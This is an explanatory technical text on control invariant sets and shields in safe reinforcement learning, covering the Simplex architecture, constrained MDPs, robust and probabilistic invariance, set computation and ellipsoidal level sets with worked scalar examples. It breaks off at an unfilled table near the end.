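# Control invariant sets in safe reinforcement learning: definition, verification and the permissiveness of shields

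## Learned policies, safe states and shields

In safe reinforcement learning, a shield checks each action a learned controller proposes before the action reaches the machine, and lets a simpler, trusted controller take over when the check fails. Some authors call it a safety filter. Many shields use a control invariant set, a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Shields are useful when people want a neural network to drive, fly or balance something but cannot prove that the network will never make a serious mistake.

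### States, actions and the safe set

The theory treats a machine and its surroundings as one system that moves in discrete time steps. The state, x(t), is a list of numbers that describes the system at step t. For a pole balanced on a cart, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The action, u(t), is whatever the controller can set, here the push on the cart. The disturbance, w(t), covers influences the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. A function f, the dynamics, turns the three into the next state:

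x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control engineering, starts from this equation. It also includes model errors in w, since a wrong prediction and a gust of wind both make the actual state differ from the predicted one.

A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action. Given a policy, a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, the dynamics determine a trajectory, which is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. An equilibrium is a state x_eq in which some action u_eq keeps the system when there is no disturbance, so that f(x_eq, u_eq, 0) = x_eq. An equilibrium can be unstable, as when a pencil is balanced on its point.

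The safe set contains the states that currently break no safety constraint. It can have an irregular shape. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, for example, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build theirs from boxes and flat-sided regions and then cut out the obstacles.

A system whose state is a single number is enough to show most of what follows:

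x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and safe states |x| ≤ 10

The state x is like the lean of something that tends to topple, and u is like a correcting push of limited strength. Zero is an equilibrium with u = 0. Without control or disturbance, the state after t steps is 1.2ᵗ times the starting state. From x = 1, the system leaves the safe set at step 13, when x reaches 10.7. Starting at x = 0.01 only delays this to step 38. Since even the smallest disturbance pushes the state off zero, a controller has to keep acting for the system to stay safe.

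### What reinforcement learning leaves open

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, tries an action, observes the new state and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many practice runs, or episodes, it adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Communications of the ACM, points out that this gives no safety guarantee during learning or afterwards. An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of those will be unsafe. After training, it takes the actions it rates best, but these may also be unsafe.

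Subtracting reward for accidents is the obvious remedy, but a policy that maximises expected reward may still risk them. Suppose a collision loses 100 points, and a shortcut gains 2 points but ends in a collision once in a hundred runs. The expected loss is only 1 point, so the policy will take the shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same figure of −100 in a warning, and adds that the designer may have scaled the penalty wrongly or that the agent's estimate of future reward may extrapolate poorly. A larger penalty can make the shortcut a net loss, but *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) notes that methods of this kind often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones that hardly complete the task when it is large.

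Another family of methods takes safety out of the reward altogether. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a separate cost c to unsafe events and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

E[ Σ c(x(t), u(t)) ] ≤ d

The constraint is weak because it limits only the expected cost. If a crash ends the run and has a cost of 1, and d is 0.01, then a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the limit holds on average over many episodes but does not rule out overheating in any particular one. The average is also taken over starting states, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes, so good results from some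 starting states can offset violations from others.

Averaging a constraint over runs is reasonable for battery charge or joint wear, because slightly exceeding the limit in one run does little harm. Other constraints can't be averaged this way. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single violation breaks the glass, and good results in other runs don't make up for it.

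In theory, setting d to zero rules out crashes, because costs cannot be negative and any chance of a crash would make the expected cost positive. In practice, training does not reliably reach zero. Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing methods and their own, SB-TRPO, with the limit at zero on simulated robots in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. On an easy task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, SB-TRPO kept almost every episode free of violations. On one of the harder tasks, where a simulated car must reach goals among hazards, the safest method completed 89% of its episodes without a violation, but its average reward was negative. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on that task but completed only 66% of its episodes without a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

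### How a shield works

A shield acts on the learned policy's output rather than making the policy itself safe. At each time step, the policy proposes an action based on the current state, and the shield uses a model of the dynamics to check where that action could lead. If the action passes the check, it goes to the system unchanged. If it fails, the backup policy, a simpler controller that engineers trust, supplies the action instead.

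Könighofer and colleagues call the loop just described post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the agent first receives a list of the safe actions and picks one. Schoellig and colleagues describe filters that compute the safe action closest to the proposed one instead of switching to a backup policy. All of these can run during and after training. When post-shielding runs during training, the reward must be paired with the action the system actually received, or the agent learns from mismatched actions and rewards.

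The arrangement is attractive because it changes what has to be proved. Certifying a neural network directly would mean showing that it picks an acceptable action in every state it might meet. This is hard even for small networks. Wagner and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. For the pole on the cart, with four inputs and one output, a network of that size has about 4,500 adjustable parameters, while a linear backup controller has four. With a shield in place, the proof has to show that the backup policy keeps the system safe starting from any state in which it may have to take over, and that the check never lets the system leave those states. The proof does not involve the learned policy, which, as Goodall and Belardinelli stress, could be an arbitrary neural network.

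Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the argument with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other, Bubble Sort, is slow and simple. The fast program can rearrange the list but not alter its items, and a single pass checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort runs instead. The output is always correct, even though nobody has proved anything about the fast program. Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore allows a command of unknown quality only if the simple controller can still stabilise the resulting state.

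This reduces how much must be proved, but some proof is still needed. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers assume a verified backup controller and a correct rule for switching to it, which skips much of the difficult work. A shield's guarantees also depend on the model. The shield can keep a system out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

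### From Simplex to shields

The design is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were trying to help operators of factories and defence systems, who kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the plant. The standard protection was to run copies of the program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe why this fails for upgrades. A new program has no effect if only a minority of the computers run it, and if the majority run it, a bug in it makes the system fail.

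Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, evaluates a new controller by its effect on the plant. It separates operational states from mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs, with hazardous states in between. If a plant cannot fail harmlessly, a trusted safety controller is ready to take over. They demonstrated the design on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even to add bugs. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

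Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. In current descriptions of Simplex, such as that of Maderbacher and colleagues, the unverified controller may be a neural network, and the three parts then correspond closely to the learned policy, the backup policy and the shield.

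The word "shield" comes from formal methods, a field in which computer scientists prove properties of programs and hardware. Roderick Bloem and colleagues had proposed attaching a small, automatically constructed component to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018). They compute the shield before learning starts, from a coarse, finite model of the environment and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens". They treat safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. They also asked for minimum interference, meaning that the shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety.

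Shields have since spread from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving, though Könighofer and colleagues describe these as first steps. The best current methods handle finite models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone tries to hit it. The shielded agent never violated the safety specification, even in training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded one needed. In another, wind sometimes blew the drone off course. A shield that permitted no risk sent it the long way round a building, which reduced its reward, while shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings.

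### Looking past the next state

A shield must do more than check whether the next state lies in the safe set, because by the time a violation is one step away, there may be no action left that prevents it. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

The same thing happens in the scalar system. Suppose that x = 4, there is no disturbance, and the learned policy proposes u = +1. The next state is 1.2 × 4 + 1 = 5.8, well inside the limit of 10, so the simple shield allows the action. Even if the controller then applies the strongest correction, u = −1, at every step, the state rises to 5.96, then 6.15, then 6.38. It reaches 9.95 at step 11 and crosses the limit at step 12, at 10.94. No other sequence of allowed actions from 5.8 would have done better. If the controller had chosen u = −1 at x = 4, the state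 would have fallen to 3.8, then 3.56, and continued towards zero.

A single action therefore made the violation unavoidable eleven steps before it occurred, even though every state in between was in the safe set. At each step, a shield has to check whether the system can still be kept safe forever after the action, which is harder than checking whether the next state is safe.

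## What a control invariant set is

A car moving at 20 m/s, whose brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose a wall stands 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve. The car isn't touching anything, so its state is in the safe set. But even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

At speed v, the stopping distance is v²/10 metres. If d is the distance to the wall, the car can still avoid a crash from every state with

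d ≥ v²/10

If the driver brakes fully in such a state, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the inequality holds until the car stops. The states that satisfy it form a control invariant set. A shield for this car must preserve d ≥ v²/10, not just d > 0.

### Invariance under one controller

The simplest case has a single fixed controller π and no disturbance. A set S is invariant under π if

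f(x, π(x), 0) ∈ S for every x ∈ S

If x(0) is in S, this condition ensures that x(1) is too. Applying it again at x(1) puts x(2) in S, and so on. To show that the state stays in S forever, it is therefore enough to check one step from every state in S. Many authors call such a set "positively invariant" or "forward invariant", since the condition does not restrict where the state came from.

In the scalar system, the controller u = −0.4x turns x into 0.8x and respects the limit |u| ≤ 1 while |x| ≤ 2.5, so the interval |x| ≤ 2.5 is invariant under it. The same interval is not invariant under the weaker controller u = −0.1x, which turns x into 1.1x. Calling a set invariant therefore requires specifying the controller.

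The theory began with differential equations, in which time runs continuously. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published a necessary and sufficient condition for a closed set to be invariant. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. At each point of the set, the equation moves the state in a particular direction. Nagumo's condition requires that other points of the set, arbitrarily close and slightly later in time, lie in almost exactly that direction. Interior points meet this condition automatically, so only the boundary needs checking.

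Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the form engineers now use, which describes the set as the states where a smooth function h is at least zero. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. For the car, h = d − v²/10, and full braking holds h constant. Ames and colleagues add that others, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, rediscovered the theorem independently.

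Some differential equations have several solutions from the same starting point. Nagumo's condition ensures only that at least one of them stays in the set, which the modern form does not make clear. To ensure that all of them stay, Nagumo needed a further assumption that limits how quickly the right-hand side of the equation changes just outside the set.

In discrete time, the test has to cover every state in the set, not just the boundary, because the state can jump from the interior to the outside. Under the rule x(t+1) = 2 − 3x(t)², both ends of the interval |x| ≤ 1 go to −1, which is in the interval, but x = 0 goes to 2.

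### Leaving the action open

Control invariance does not tie the set to a particular controller. A set C is control invariant if

for every x ∈ C there is an allowed action u with f(x, u, 0) ∈ C

The action that keeps the system in C can differ from state to state. Choosing one such action for each state in C gives a policy under which C is invariant, so a control invariant set is one that at least one policy makes invariant. For a shield, C must also lie inside the safe set.

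In the scalar system, it is hardest to stay inside an interval |x| ≤ c from its endpoints. From x = c, the strongest correction leads to 1.2c − 1, which is at most c exactly when c ≤ 5. At x = 5, the strongest correction only keeps the state where it is, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. The largest control invariant interval around zero is therefore |x| ≤ 5.

No state beyond 5 can belong to any control invariant set inside the safe set, whatever the shape of the set. If x(t) > 5, then for every allowed action

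x(t+1) − 5 ≥ 1.2 (x(t) − 5)

so the excess over 5 grows by at least a fifth at each step until the state passes 10. This accounts for the late failure in the earlier example, where one bad action took the state from 4 to 5.8. The excess was then 0.8, and it took eleven steps to grow past 5.

*Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a controller can satisfy the constraints for all time if and only if the initial state lies in an invariant set. The "if" direction follows directly from the definition. For the "only if" direction, suppose that some sequence of actions keeps the system in the safe set forever. Then the states it passes through form a control invariant set, because each has an action that leads to the next. Any shield that keeps a system safe forever is therefore keeping it in a control invariant set, even if its designer never computed one.

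The discrete-time theory goes back to *Infinite Time Reachability* (Bertsekas, 1972). Bertsekas specified a region around a reference point and looked for a controller that would keep the state in it at all times, whatever an uncertain disturbance did, whereas designers of regulators usually minimised a total penalty on deviations from the reference point. He called control invariant sets "strongly reachable", and proved that a controller can keep the state in a region forever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the region contains a strongly reachable set. He also showed that if a policy that changes over time can keep the state in the region, a fixed policy can too.

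Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, which dates from 1976, deals with systems that must satisfy constraints to survive, in biology and economics as well as engineering. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one possible evolution satisfies the constraints forever. For the systems in this text without disturbance, the viability kernel of the safe set is the largest control invariant set inside it. The theory also includes an invariance kernel, the set of states from which every possible evolution satisfies the constraints forever. In the scalar system, the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 5, but the invariance kernel is empty. If the system starts at x = 0 and the controller holds u = +1, the state leaves the safe set at step 7, and from every other starting state in the safe set some constant input also drives the system out.

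By 1999 the literature on invariant sets was large. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999), a survey with 178 references, covers their uses in constrained control, robustness analysis, controller design and optimisation.

### Disturbances

With a disturbance w that can take any value in a set W, one more condition enters. A set C is robust control invariant if

for every x ∈ C there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u, w) ∈ C for every w ∈ W

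The order of the phrases matters because the controller picks u knowing x but not w, so a single action has to work for every possible disturbance. Bertsekas needed only the set of possible disturbance values, not their probabilities.

Let |w| ≤ δ in the scalar system. From x = c, the worst case after the strongest correction is 1.2c − 1 + δ, and this is at most c exactly when

c ≤ 5(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.5, the largest robust set is |x| ≤ 2.5, and the controller u = −0.4x from above keeps the state inside it. A disturbance one-twentieth the size of the safe limit has halved the set. Because w also includes model errors, a poor model shrinks the set just as a strong wind does.

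A robust set can also be too small. Whatever action the controller takes, the disturbance spreads the possible next states over an interval of length 2δ, and that whole interval must fit inside C. An interval |x| ≤ c therefore needs c ≥ δ as well as c ≤ 5(1 − δ). Both can hold only if δ ≤ 5(1 − δ), which gives δ ≤ 5/6. The same bound applies to sets of other shapes, because their highest point cannot exceed 5(1 − δ), their lowest point cannot fall below −5(1 − δ), and the two must be at least 2δ apart. When δ exceeds 5/6, the safe set contains no robust control invariant set.

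When δ = 0.9, the controller can lose control of the state even though its strongest push, 1, is larger than the largest gust, because it must choose each push before it knows the gust. From x = 0 the best action is u = 0, and a gust can then take the state to 0.9. From there, the system's own drift and another gust can together outweigh the strongest correction, so in the worst case the state goes to 0.98, then 1.08, and passes 10 at step 19. If the controller could measure each gust before acting, it could hold the state in |x| ≤ 0.5 forever.

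Robust invariance depends on a limit to the disturbance. If w followed a normal distribution, gusts of every size would have some chance of occurring, and no bounded set would be robust for the scalar system. A probabilistic definition tolerates a small chance of leaving. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, study reinforcement learning in random environments, where they consider a hard guarantee often too restrictive. In their definition, a subset C of the safe set is an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from every state in C, some policy achieves

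Pr( x(k) ∈ C for k = 0, 1, …, N ) ≥ 1 − ε

The horizon N is an essential part of the definition. Suppose that the gusts in the scalar system are independent and that |w| exceeds 0.5 in one step out of a thousand on average. With u = −0.4x, the state then stays in |x| ≤ 2.5 for ten steps with probability at least 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so the interval qualifies for N = 10 and ε = 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability drops to 37%. A small ε therefore guarantees little for a machine that runs all day unless N is correspondingly large.

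*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It also assumes random transitions, but it requires the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero. Its controlled-invariant sets contain every next state that the chosen action could produce, however unlikely. This is the robust definition with W as the set of all disturbances that can occur. It suits systems in which engineers can justify a firm limit on the disturbance, but in many random environments no set satisfies it.

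### Why a largest set exists

The union of two control invariant sets, C₁ and C₂, is also control invariant. If a state is in C₁, some action keeps the next state in C₁, and therefore in the union. The same reasoning applies to states in C₂. The argument holds for any number of sets and also with disturbances, because an action that keeps every possible next state in C₁ keeps them all in the union.

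The union of all control invariant sets inside the safe set is itself control invariant and contains each of them, so it is the maximal control invariant set. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) uses this argument to define the maximal set for linear systems with disturbances. The maximal set can be empty, as it is in the scalar system when δ > 5/6.

A subset of a control invariant set need not be control invariant. Consider a system with no actions that rotates the plane anticlockwise by 45° at each step. A disc of radius 1 around the origin is invariant, since rotation preserves distances from the centre. But the inscribed square with a corner at (0.71, 0.71) is not invariant, because one step takes that corner to (0, 1), above the square's top edge.

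The same thing happens in less artificial systems. Among the car's states with d ≥ v²/10, those with a speed between 10 and 20 m/s do not form a control invariant set, because a car cannot keep approaching a wall at 10 m/s or more forever. In the scalar system with |w| ≤ 0.5, the interval |x| ≤ 2.5 is robust control invariant but |x| ≤ 0.4 is not, because a single disturbance can carry the state out of it. An engineer who shrinks a verified set to gain a margin, or cuts a piece out of it to avoid a new obstacle, therefore has to verify the result again, even though the smaller set looks more cautious.

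The intersection of two control invariant sets may not be control invariant. If both sets are invariant under the same controller, their intersection is too, because a state in both sets has its next state in both. But two control invariant sets may need different actions at the same state. For example, a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop but still able to swerve into a free lane on either side. Its present state together with the safe states in the left lane can form a control invariant set, and so can its present state together with the safe states in the right lane. These two sets share only the present state, and the car cannot stay there, so their intersection is not control invariant.

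### Safe sets, regions of attraction and barrier functions

Several other sets are easy to confuse with a control invariant set, partly because authors use the same words differently.

Without disturbance, the safe set in the scalar system is twice as wide as the maximal control invariant set. Terminology varies between papers. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use "safe set" as this report does. They place a small "base set" inside it, which a simple controller provably never leaves. A larger control invariant set lies between the two and contains the states from which a backup policy can return to the base set in time. Ames and colleagues instead use "safe set" for the set that their controller keeps invariant. Readers who take it to mean the set of currently harmless states will misunderstand their theorems.

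A region of attraction contains the states from which a controller brings the system to an equilibrium. Ames and colleagues explain how this differs from a control invariant set with a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 in work on program correctness. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Staying in a set is a safety property, and reaching an equilibrium is a liveness property. A robot arm may return to rest from a given position and still hit an obstacle on the way, so a region of attraction guarantees safety only if its definition also requires every state on the way to be safe. With that requirement, the region is invariant under the controller.

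The reverse also fails, since a controller may be able to keep a system safe without ever bringing it to rest at the equilibrium. *On general relations between null-controllable and controlled invariant sets* (Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann, 2014) compares the largest control invariant set with the set of states that a controller can steer to zero in finitely many steps without breaking a constraint. One of its examples is the scalar system without disturbance. The largest control invariant set there is |x| ≤ 5, but only states with |x| < 5 can reach zero, because at x = 5 the strongest correction only holds the state where it is.

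For linear systems the difference is never larger than this. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann prove that, under standard assumptions, the two sets agree except possibly at the boundary. They then show that the result breaks down for a system that is only slightly more complicated:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + (0.4 + 0.8x(t))u(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 2

Here the strength of the control depends on the state, and at x = −0.5 the control has no effect. The whole safe set, from −2 to 2, is control invariant, but only states above −0.4 can reach zero. From x = −1, the controller can keep the state in the safe set forever but can never get it past −0.4. A method that finds only states that can return to the equilibrium would miss two-fifths of this control invariant set.

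A barrier function can be used to describe a set and certify that it is control invariant. Any smooth function h defines a set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, but that set may not be control invariant. For example, if h = d, the distance to the wall, the set is the car's safe set. A moving car that has just reached d = 0 keeps reducing d however hard it brakes, so the boundary condition fails. Ames and colleagues reserve the name "control barrier function" for an h where, at every state, some allowed action makes the rate of change of h at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This allows h to fall while it is positive, but the permitted rate of fall goes to zero as h does. Under mild conditions, the set h ≥ 0 is then control invariant. Conversely, if a controller keeps a closed and bounded set of this form invariant, h is a control barrier function on that set.

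Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving stability, also yield invariant sets. A Lyapunov function V is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory, so no trajectory can leave a set of the form V(x) ≤ c. But the same holds for every smaller value of c, so the state can never move to a higher value of V, even deep inside the set. Ames and colleagues regard this as too restrictive when the aim is only to stay safe. For example, a car 200 metres from the wall can safely accelerate as long as it keeps d ≥ v²/10.

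### Working inward from the safe set

The existence proof does not say how to find the maximal set. The standard procedure, whose convergence Bertsekas analysed, starts with the safe set as C₀ and repeatedly removes the states from which the system might be forced out:

C_{k+1} = the states x ∈ C_k for which some allowed u gives f(x, u, w) ∈ C_k for every w ∈ W

After k rounds, C_k contains exactly the states from which a controller can keep the system in the safe set for at least k steps. If a round removes nothing, the procedure has found the maximal control invariant set and can stop.

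For the rotating plane with the inscribed square as the safe set, the first round cuts off the four corners and leaves a regular octagon with 83% of the square's area. A rotation by 45° maps the octagon onto itself, so the second round removes nothing.

For the scalar system, by contrast, the procedure never finishes. If C_k is |x| ≤ c, the next set contains the states from which the strongest correction leads to c or less. This requires 1.2x − 1 ≤ c, so the new bound is (c + 1)/1.2. Starting at 10, the bounds are 9.17, 8.47, 7.89, 7.41 and so on. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann give the general formula 5(1 + 1/1.2ᵏ), which approaches 5 but never reaches it. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, note that for systems with a control input, the procedure is not guaranteed in general to finish in finitely many rounds.

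Stopping early leaves a set that is too large. After two rounds the set is |x| ≤ 8.47. From x = 8.47, the strongest correction leads to 9.17, which is outside the set, then to 10 and 11. A shield that relied on this set would accept a state from which the system must break the constraint within three steps. More rounds delay the failure but don't prevent it. The state x = 5.8 from the earlier example stays in the set for ten rounds and is removed in the eleventh, because a controller can keep the system safe from there for only ten steps.

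Working outward avoids this problem. The procedure starts from a set already known to be control invariant and, in each round, adds the states from which some action leads into the current set without breaking a constraint. In the scalar system without disturbance, it can start from x = 0, because u = 0 keeps the state there. After k rounds, the limit on |x| is 5(1 − 1/1.2ᵏ), which approaches 5 from below. The table gives the limit c of the set |x| ≤ c after different numbers of rounds.

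| Rounds | Inward from the safe set | Outward from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 8.47 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 7.01 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.81 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 5.13 | 4.87 |

Every set in the middle column contains states that are bound to fail, while every set in the right-hand column is control invariant. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) draws the same contrast for linear systems with disturbances. If the inward procedure is stopped early, it may return a set that is not robust control invariant, which makes the set less useful for designing a controller. The outward procedure returns a robust control invariant set whenever it is stopped, but it needs a control invariant set to start from, often a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium.

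The inward procedure can also show that the safe set contains no nonempty control invariant set. With |w| ≤ 0.5, the limits are 8.75, 7.71 and so on, approaching 2.5. With |w| ≤ 0.9, they fall to 0.86 after 18 rounds, which leaves a set 1.71 long. The gusts spread the next states over an interval of length 1.8, which does not fit inside that set, so round 19 leaves it empty. This matches the worst case from x = 0 above, in which the state left the safe set at step 19.

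The procedure does not always reach the maximal set, even after infinitely many rounds. Suppose the controller first chooses a whole number, which then falls by one at each step, and the system fails when the number reaches zero. The controller can survive any given number of steps by choosing a large enough number, so no round ever removes the starting state. But it cannot survive forever, so the maximal set is empty. Bertsekas gives other examples of this kind and a condition that excludes them. If the safe set and the sets of allowed actions and disturbances are closed and bounded, f is continuous and the disturbance is added to the next state, then the states that survive every round are exactly the maximal control invariant set. The scalar system meets this condition. With finitely many states and actions, as in any computation on a digital computer, the procedure reaches the maximal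 set in a finite number of rounds.

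## Growing an ellipsoid around an equilibrium

The rounds of the outward procedure soon require too much computation as the state gains coordinates. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²² in eleven. A common shortcut is to fix a controller that is linear near an equilibrium and restrict the set to an ellipsoid of fixed shape centred there, leaving only its size to be found. A shield can use the resulting set if the controller respects the action limits, although the set is usually smaller than the maximal one.

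### From an equilibrium to a controller

Near an equilibrium, smooth dynamics are almost linear. Let z = x − x_eq be the deviation of the state and v = u − u_eq the deviation of the action. Without disturbance,

z(t+1) ≈ Az(t) + Bv(t)

The matrices A and B contain the partial derivatives of f at the equilibrium. An engineer with only a simulator can estimate them by nudging each coordinate of the state and action in turn and recording how the next state changes. Goodall and Belardinelli did this for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with eleven state coordinates and three joint torques. They also had to compute u_eq numerically, since the joints need some torque to hold the robot still.

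The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises the total cost

Σ ( zᵀQz + vᵀRv )

for the linearised system. The engineer chooses the positive definite matrices Q and R. A larger Q makes deviations more expensive, and a larger R makes control effort more expensive. If the action has no limits, the best policy is linear, v = −Kz, and standard software finds the matrix K by solving an equation named after Riccati. The controller for the real system is then

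u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq)

The scalar system is already linear, with A = 1.2 and B = 1. For Q = 0.56 and R = 1, LQR gives K = 0.7, so the controller is u = −0.7x and turns x into 0.5x. LQR does not account for the limit |u| ≤ 1. When |x| exceeds 1.43, −0.7x falls outside this limit, and the system receives +1 or −1 instead.

### From the controller to a shape

Under this controller, the linearised system follows z(t+1) = Mz(t), with M = A − BK. To find a suitable ellipsoid, the engineer picks another positive definite matrix H and solves the Lyapunov equation for P:

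MᵀPM − P = −H

If the controller stabilises the linearised system, the equation has exactly one solution, and P is positive definite. The function

V(x) = (x − x_eq)ᵀP(x − x_eq)

then falls by exactly zᵀHz at each step of the linearised system. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the continuous-time version of the equation and notes that engineers often use its solution as a candidate Lyapunov function for the nonlinear system.

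The LQR calculation also supplies a P. The total future cost from a deviation z is zᵀSz, where S solves the Riccati equation, and S also solves the Lyapunov equation for H = Q + KᵀRK. *Robust Co-Design of Canonical Underactuated Systems for Increased Certifiable Stability* (Girlanda, Shala and colleagues, 2024) uses S as P, so it only has to find the size of the ellipsoid.

In the scalar system, H = 0.75 gives P = 1 and V = x², while the LQR cost is 1.4x². Both functions have the same family of intervals as sublevel sets. With two or more coordinates, however, the choice of H affects the ellipsoid's proportions and tilt.

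The ellipsoidal level set E(c) contains the states with V(x) ≤ c. Its semi-axes have lengths √(c/λ), one for each eigenvalue λ of P. Changing c therefore changes the ellipsoid's size but not its shape.

### Where the level sets are invariant

As with any Lyapunov function, E(c) is invariant if V does not increase in one step from any state in it, although this condition is stricter than invariance requires.

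For the linearised system, V falls from every state except the equilibrium. The real system differs by an error that grows roughly with the square of the deviation from the equilibrium. This error changes V by an amount that grows with the cube of the deviation, while the drop in V from the Lyapunov equation grows only with the square, so the drop dominates close to the equilibrium. Every sufficiently small level set is therefore invariant if f is smooth, u_eq lies strictly inside the action limits and there is no disturbance. The required size depends on how strongly the dynamics curve, so this argument doesn't determine it.

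Tedrake works through a case in continuous time. The system is

dx/dt = −x + x³

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ has the linearisation dx/dt = −x at zero, under which every state converges to zero. The Lyapunov equation for this linearisation gives V = x²/2. Under the full system, V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1, where the cubic term is larger than the linear one. The states with |x| < 1 therefore form an invariant set, and states with |x| > 1 diverge.

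Limits on the action have a similar effect even when the dynamics are linear. In the scalar system with u = −0.7x, V falls to a quarter at each step while |x| ≤ 1.43. For larger positive x, the controller saturates and applies its strongest correction, which reduces x only if x is below the limit of 5 found earlier. Considering only the region where the controller never saturates would give a limit of 1.43, less than a third of the true one.

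The ellipsoid must also fit inside the safe set. Along coordinate i, E(c) extends √(c(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) to each side of the equilibrium, so a bound on a single coordinate is easy to check. In the scalar system, this condition would allow any c up to 100, but invariance fails at c = 25.

### Doubling the size until a test fails

The growing algorithm looks for a large invariant level set by trying successive sizes. It tests each size with rollouts, which are simulated runs of the system from chosen starting states under a fixed controller.

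```
c ← a small starting size
best ← none
repeat at most k times:
    if E(c) is not inside the safe set: stop
    draw m starting states from E(c)
    run the system from each one under the fixed controller
    if any run leaves E(c): stop
    best ← c
    c ← 2c
return best
```

Goodall and Belardinelli tested each size with 256 rollouts and allowed up to eight doublings of c, which would multiply c by 256 and the length of every axis by 16. They report that the test succeeded three times for the hopping robot and then failed. Passing the rollouts is evidence that a level set is invariant, but it does not prove it.

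Picking starting states from a box around the ellipsoid and discarding those outside the ellipsoid is inefficient in high dimensions. An eleven-dimensional ball fills only 0.09% of the cube around it, so about 1,100 draws would yield one usable state. Shala, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Free-Floating Systems under Time-Varying LQR Control*, found this method infeasible for a satellite with a robot arm. They instead drew points directly from a ball, then stretched and rotated the ball into the ellipsoid.

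The scalar system needs no sampling, because the state that ends up furthest out after one step always starts at the edge. With P = 1 and a starting size of c = 1, the algorithm gives the following results.

| c | Edge of the interval | Next state from the edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
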